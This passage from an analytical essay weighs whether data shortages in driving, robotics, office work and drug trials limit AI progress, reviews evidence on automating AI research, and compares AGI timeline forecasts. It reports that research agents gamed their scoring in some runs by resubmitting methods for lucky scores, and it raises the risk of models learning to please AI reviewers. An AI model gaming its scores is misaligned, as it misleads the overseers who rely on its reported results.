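Four months of recording would be enough for a payroll clerk or a customer service agent, but for someone who chooses products, it would capture hundreds of meetings and no outcomes.

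### When companies keep their records

Companies already hold many of the most useful records and may refuse to sell them, even at the high prices Davidson proposes. He notes that some owners might want to keep running their own business, or might hold out for a larger share of the gains.

He therefore puts more weight on training a private version of the AI for each company, but each version would then get much less experience. A company with 20 people in a role would produce less than seven years of experience in four months, and would need 15 years to produce 300 years of it.

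Companies' refusal to share data is more damaging if AI learns inefficiently. It would hardly matter if AI learned as efficiently as people, since seven years of experience is enough to make most employees good at their jobs. But if AI still needed hundreds of years of experience, only the largest employers could train a useful version alone.

An AI company can also approach employees instead of employers. Wired reported in January 2026 that OpenAI wanted real assignments from contractors' current and former jobs, with confidential details removed (*OpenAI Is Asking Contractors to Upload Work From Past Jobs to Evaluate the Performance of AI Agents*). The contractors were to supply the original request and the finished file, such as a report or a spreadsheet. A lawyer told Wired that a company collecting work this way could face claims of taking trade secrets.

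The scheme is much more limited than Davidson's proposal. OpenAI wanted the files to test its models, and a finished spreadsheet leaves out the steps that produced it. Still, the scheme shows that AI companies will accept some legal risk to get examples of real work, and that they can get a few without an agreement with the employer.

### Experiments and clinical trials

Much of the data missing in medicine doesn't exist yet because nobody has done the experiment. *Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (van Dyck, Swanson and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial that compared the drug lecanemab with a placebo in 1,795 people over 18 months. People given the drug declined about 27% less, but the disease progresses slowly, so a much shorter trial could easily have missed the difference. Enrolling the participants took about two more years. If each trial had to build on the results of the last,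 a company could complete fewer than three such trials in a decade.

Companies can run several trials at once. If each drug has a 10% chance of working, ten simultaneous trials have a 65% chance of finding at least one that does. An AI that could choose drugs with a 20% chance of working would raise that to 89%. Better choices would avoid many failed trials and the years of work that go into them, but the first result would still take three and a half years.

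Researchers can sometimes use an early sign of success instead of waiting for the final outcome. Brain scans show whether a drug has cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease, long before anyone can measure a difference in memory. But several earlier drugs reduced amyloid without clearly slowing patients' decline. An AI that learned from scans alone might learn to design drugs that clear amyloid without helping patients.

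Models can replace some experiments when there is a long public record to learn from. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins mostly from about 170,000 structures that scientists had worked out through experiments and added to a public database over 50 years, starting in 1971. It can often predict in minutes what a laboratory might need months to measure, but a doctor can't tell from a protein's shape whether a drug will help.

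A disputed discovery from September 2026 shows how hard it can be to distinguish an AI's contribution from the laboratory work behind it. Reuters reported Anthropic's account in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions). In a later New York Times article, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

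If the group's account is right, Claude started from years of experiments people had already done. It may still have made a valuable contribution, since many laboratories have results they can't explain. But the case would not show that AI can do without slow experiments. The evidence would be stronger if Claude made a prediction from published data alone, before anyone had tested it, and a laboratory later confirmed it. The group's account also suggests that scientists may show an AI unpublished findings in return for help, which would give it another way to obtain withheld data.

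### Which shortages money can end

All four domains have a mixture of costly, withheld and not-yet-existing data, but in different proportions.

| Domain | Costly | Withheld | Does not exist until someone acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Ordinary miles in new cities | Other companies' recordings | How people react to a new kind of vehicle |
| Robots | Demonstrations in many homes and factories | Recordings of private homes and production lines | How a new robot fails in daily use |
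| Office work | Recordings of common jobs | Company files and client conversations | Results of a new product or strategy |
| Laboratory science | Routine measurements | Unpublished and failed experiments | Long-term effects of a new drug |

Driving and robotics data are mostly expensive to collect, but the amounts that Waymo and Generalist AI have collected suggest that large companies can afford them. Office data are mostly withheld, except in jobs where results take a long time to appear. In drug development, the most important data often don't exist yet.

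Better sample efficiency would help with all of these shortages, but least with data that nobody has produced yet. A learner that needed a hundredth as many examples would cut the cost of robot demonstrations about a hundredfold, and it could learn an office job from the few companies willing to share their data. But suppose a cure for a disease would take ten rounds of drug trials, each lasting three and a half years. A learner that got twice as much from each round would finish in 17.5 years instead of 35, and even a perfect learner would have to wait for one trial to confirm its answer.

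People face this limit too. AGI would only need judgement about as good as a skilled drug developer's, which it might be able to learn from past trials if their owners released the full records. So the need for data that don't exist yet casts more doubt on whether an AI could quickly become far better than people at developing drugs than on whether it could match them.

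## Whether AI research can be automated first

A drug trial takes years, but an AI researcher can often test a new training method in hours, on computers the company already owns. This speed helps Davidson's plan to end the data shortage by first automating AI research. But the plan fails if AI research depends on skills that have few examples and no clear way to score them, and some of it probably does.

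### What can be scored and what can't

Some goals in AI research are numerical, such as making training code run faster, lowering a small model's loss or raising a benchmark score. A program can measure the result of each attempt within minutes or hours, and an AI company can make as many attempts as its computing budget allows. Data are plentiful for these goals, because every attempt produces a new example and there is a huge stock of public code to start from.

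Researchers also have to choose which question to study, decide what evidence would answer it, notice when an approach has failed and judge whether a result matters. Published papers mostly describe the choices that worked. AI companies have fuller records in their own messages and experiment logs, but these don't show what would have happened if a researcher had chosen differently. A company can find out by running the alternative too if the experiment is small, but doing this for a full-scale training run would usually cost too much.

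Expert opinion is an unreliable way to score AI research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A model trained to get papers accepted would therefore be rewarded partly for luck.

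### Improving a number that someone else has chosen

Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of checks. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The gain depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so these results don't mean that Anthropic can train real models 52 times faster. But every model started from the same code, so their results can be compared to measure improvement between models.

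AI agents also do well when the task requires them to invent a method. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built agents from Claude Opus 4.8 to look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, out of small models. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score before trying again. The score was a geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero unless it improved every one.

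For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten problems, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents beat the best human method on all seven problems, taking 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it includes some luck. The people submitted an idea without being able to test and improve it. On three of the seven problems, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities, and a few rounds of testing might have fixed that. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

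When the experimenters gave new agents a researcher's idea to start from, those agents did no better than agents that chose their own direction. This counts against the idea that agents are held back by a lack of human research taste. The agents' methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

But the measures had to be good. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 recorded runs, for example by resubmitting the same method to try for a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues caught and excluded these runs, which is harder to do when nobody knows what a genuine success looks like.

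Anthropic describes a similar pattern in an earlier experiment on whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while a group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

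### Open-ended research questions

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research questions without giving them a score to improve. They used the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question and write a paper, with $3,000 of model use, further credits for experiments and full web access. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any conference submission.

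The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Originality was the highest-scoring category, at 3 and 2 out of 4. The agents proposed much the same directions as the authors, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings.

The agents also managed the projects badly. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They finished early and spent less than half of their budget for model use, although neither had produced a paper that met its own standard. Both papers broke the conference's formatting rules, which the agents had been told to follow.

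The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults the authors later raised and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. Models could therefore judge this research better than they could do it, which is what makes a model's judgement useful as a training reward. Training on such reviews might help, though a model could also learn to write papers that merely please the reviewer.

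Two papers are a small sample, and the authors knew they were reviewing AI-written work. They may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model and software probably doesn't explain them. But they haven't yet reported results for Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, and Astra's gains on unfamiliar games suggest that the newest models may be better at changing their approach.

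Some evidence suggests that AI models' judgement is improving. Anthropic collected 129 moments from early 2026 when one of its researchers, working with Claude, had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

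These were moments when the researcher had chosen poorly, so their choices were easier to beat. In another 127 moments, the researcher's next step was strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A researcher who always took the model's advice would often replace a good decision with a worse one. The improvement between models on this measure is real, but it doesn't show that they could run a project alone.

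### What AI companies report about their own research

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company relied on its own measurements. It used an AI classifier on researchers' sessions with coding agents to estimate how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent had succeeded. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

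That figure leaves out the tasks that failed and those whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. It also doesn't distinguish a one-line correction from an intervention that saved the task. OpenAI adds that high-level planning made up very little of the text its agents wrote. Agents may plan badly, or researchers may not ask them to plan. Either way, there are few records of agents planning, which is the part of research they most need to learn.

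By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a member of its research organisation. Its researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. The company had much more computing power by then, so the increase can't all be attributed to AI agents. OpenAI's next target is an automated researcher by March 2028, which would set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026). That goes well beyond the role of an intern, who works on questions set by someone else.

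Anthropic published a different measure the same month, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is one level below full autonomy and means Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude at least "collaborates", which means doing large parts of a task under close direction. Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work measured.

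IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic built the index. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal messages and documents for July 2026 and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how much AI contributed to the tasks, and a separate Claude assigned the ratings, so Anthropic relied on its own model to grade that model's work. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that the company plans to give independent evaluators about as much access as its staff have, which may allow outsiders to check such figures.

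Even if the ratings are right, the index doesn't measure the speed of research. Suppose Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before. Research would be only about 1.35 times as fast, because 74% of the time would remain. If Claude did 90% of the work instantly, research would be ten times as fast, and any further speedup would have to come from the last tenth. Anthropic has already had a mild version of this problem. Its engineers merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and human review of that code became a bottleneck.

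### Whether faster research sustains itself

AI could make research much faster without starting an intelligence explosion, because each improvement also has to bring the next one sooner. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express this as a condition with three parts:

*r* × *u* × *k* > 1

The first, *r*, is the return to research that also appears in Davidson's argument. They set it at about 1, because estimates suggest that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year. The second, *u*, is the proportional rise in research effort that comes from gaining one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The third, *k*, is the number of points a model gains when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale). They estimate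 it at 6.5.

With *r* at 1, the loop sustains itself only if *u* is more than 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. The best available evidence on *u* is weak. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which would be too low.

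The required gain depends on the return to research:

| Return to research, *r* | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 26% |
| 1.0 | 15% |
| 1.2 | 13% |
| 1.8 | 9% |

The survey result would therefore be enough only if *r* were about 1.8, well above the values of 0.6 and 1.2 discussed alongside Davidson's argument. The required value is probably higher still, because Anthropic thinks a fourfold gain is an overestimate, as do Cunningham and colleagues. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so making staff four times as productive raises total research effort less than fourfold.

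However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent acceleration. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each of those points would have brought a gain of about 19%, which is above the threshold at *r* = 1. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Their estimate also leaves out the effect of money. Better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and wider use of AI produces records of real work. These effects could keep progress accelerating even if automated research alone could not, but they would work more slowly and depend on deployment, much as Reed expects.

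Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. That fits the estimate, but research could be going 50% faster and still fall short of a doubling.

### Acceleration in the wrong place

AI progress could accelerate without reaching the hard domains. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities needed to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. A feedback loop in which AI improves AI needs only the narrow ones. AI systems might become superhuman at speeding up code and raising benchmark scores while improving slowly at managing a company, because the company's records are missing from their training data.

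An acceleration could also stop early because AI helps with only some parts of research. Suppose a training run costs $100 million, half for processes that AI can optimise and half for processes it can't. If AI makes the first half ten times cheaper, the run costs $55 million. Even if AI made that half free, the run would still cost $50 million, and progress would slow unless AI learned to improve the rest. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

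Anthropic replies that good research judgement may matter less than people think. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer come years apart, and most progress between them comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Anthropic says Claude is already good at this kind of work. Even if Claude never developed good research judgement, each human researcher could direct far more work than before.

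This is plausible for AI progress in general but less so for the data shortage, because Davidson is counting on a new learning algorithm, which sounds more like a breakthrough than a fix. Existing methods together might yield a ninefold saving, and closing a 100,000-fold gap with people gradually would take between five and six successive gains of that size. Nobody knows whether that many are available.

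The amount of data a model needs is fairly easy to measure. Agents could test changes by training small models on 200 million tokens of text, as Kim, Kotha and colleagues did, and keep the changes that lower the loss. They could also use Davidson's test of how quickly an algorithm learns an unfamiliar game. Chen and colleagues' agents did well at a similar kind of search. Cunningham and colleagues also allow that a narrow system optimizing for benchmark scores might discover a very efficient way to learn.

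AI agents may not need good research taste to find an algorithm that learns from few examples. An algorithm that learns from late feedback or unclear goals would be harder for them to find, because it is much harder to test.

### Why forecasts differ by decades

Assumptions about these later steps can shift an AGI forecast much further than assumptions about coding. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines that arrival as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved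 Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026).

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records ("superforecasters"), published much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, its median expert gave a date of 2050 and its median superforecaster 2047. The panel's median probability that AGI arrives before 2100 was 80%. Someone who gave that probability, and thought that AGI arriving before 2100 was equally likely to come before or after 2050, would put only a 40% chance on AGI by 2050.

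The two groups are predicting different events. An automated coder has to be good at one occupation, in companies with unusually good data on it, and people could still decide what to build. AGI, as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This is stricter than being about as good as a skilled person at nearly all cognitive work, because a single occupation with too little data would delay it.

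AI is much less likely to master every kind of work by a certain date than to master any particular one. Suppose it had a 98% chance of mastering each of 50 kinds of work. If the chances were independent, it would have only a 36% chance of mastering all 50. The true figure would probably be higher, because a better learning algorithm would help with many kinds of work at once. How much higher depends largely on how well skills transfer.

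Forecasters could agree on when the automated coder will arrive and still disagree by decades about when AGI will. The table starts from Kokotajlo's mid-2028 median and adds two invented delays, one for AI to learn research judgement and another for it to then learn most other work.

| Assumption | Years to learn research judgement | Years to learn other work | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills carry over well from coding | 1 | 1 | Mid-2030 |
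| Judgement is slow to learn, but a better algorithm follows | 4 | 2 | Mid-2034 |
| Judgement comes quickly, but other work needs years of deployment | 1 | 15 | Mid-2044 |
| Both are slow | 6 | 15 | Mid-2049 |

If the automated coder arrived two years later, on Lifland's date, the result in every row would also be two years later, while changing the assumptions about hard domains moves it by up to 19 years. Evidence that AI writes code faster is mainly relevant to the starting date. Results like those of Kirgis and colleagues are relevant to the second column, and the third depends on how quickly AI can learn jobs outside the companies that build it.

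Forecasters have also been more cautious about a rapid acceleration in research than the progress on coding might suggest. Cunningham and colleagues cite a pilot study that METR published in August 2025. In it, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective computation would become three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. They answered before most of the progress in coding agents, so they might give higher figures now.
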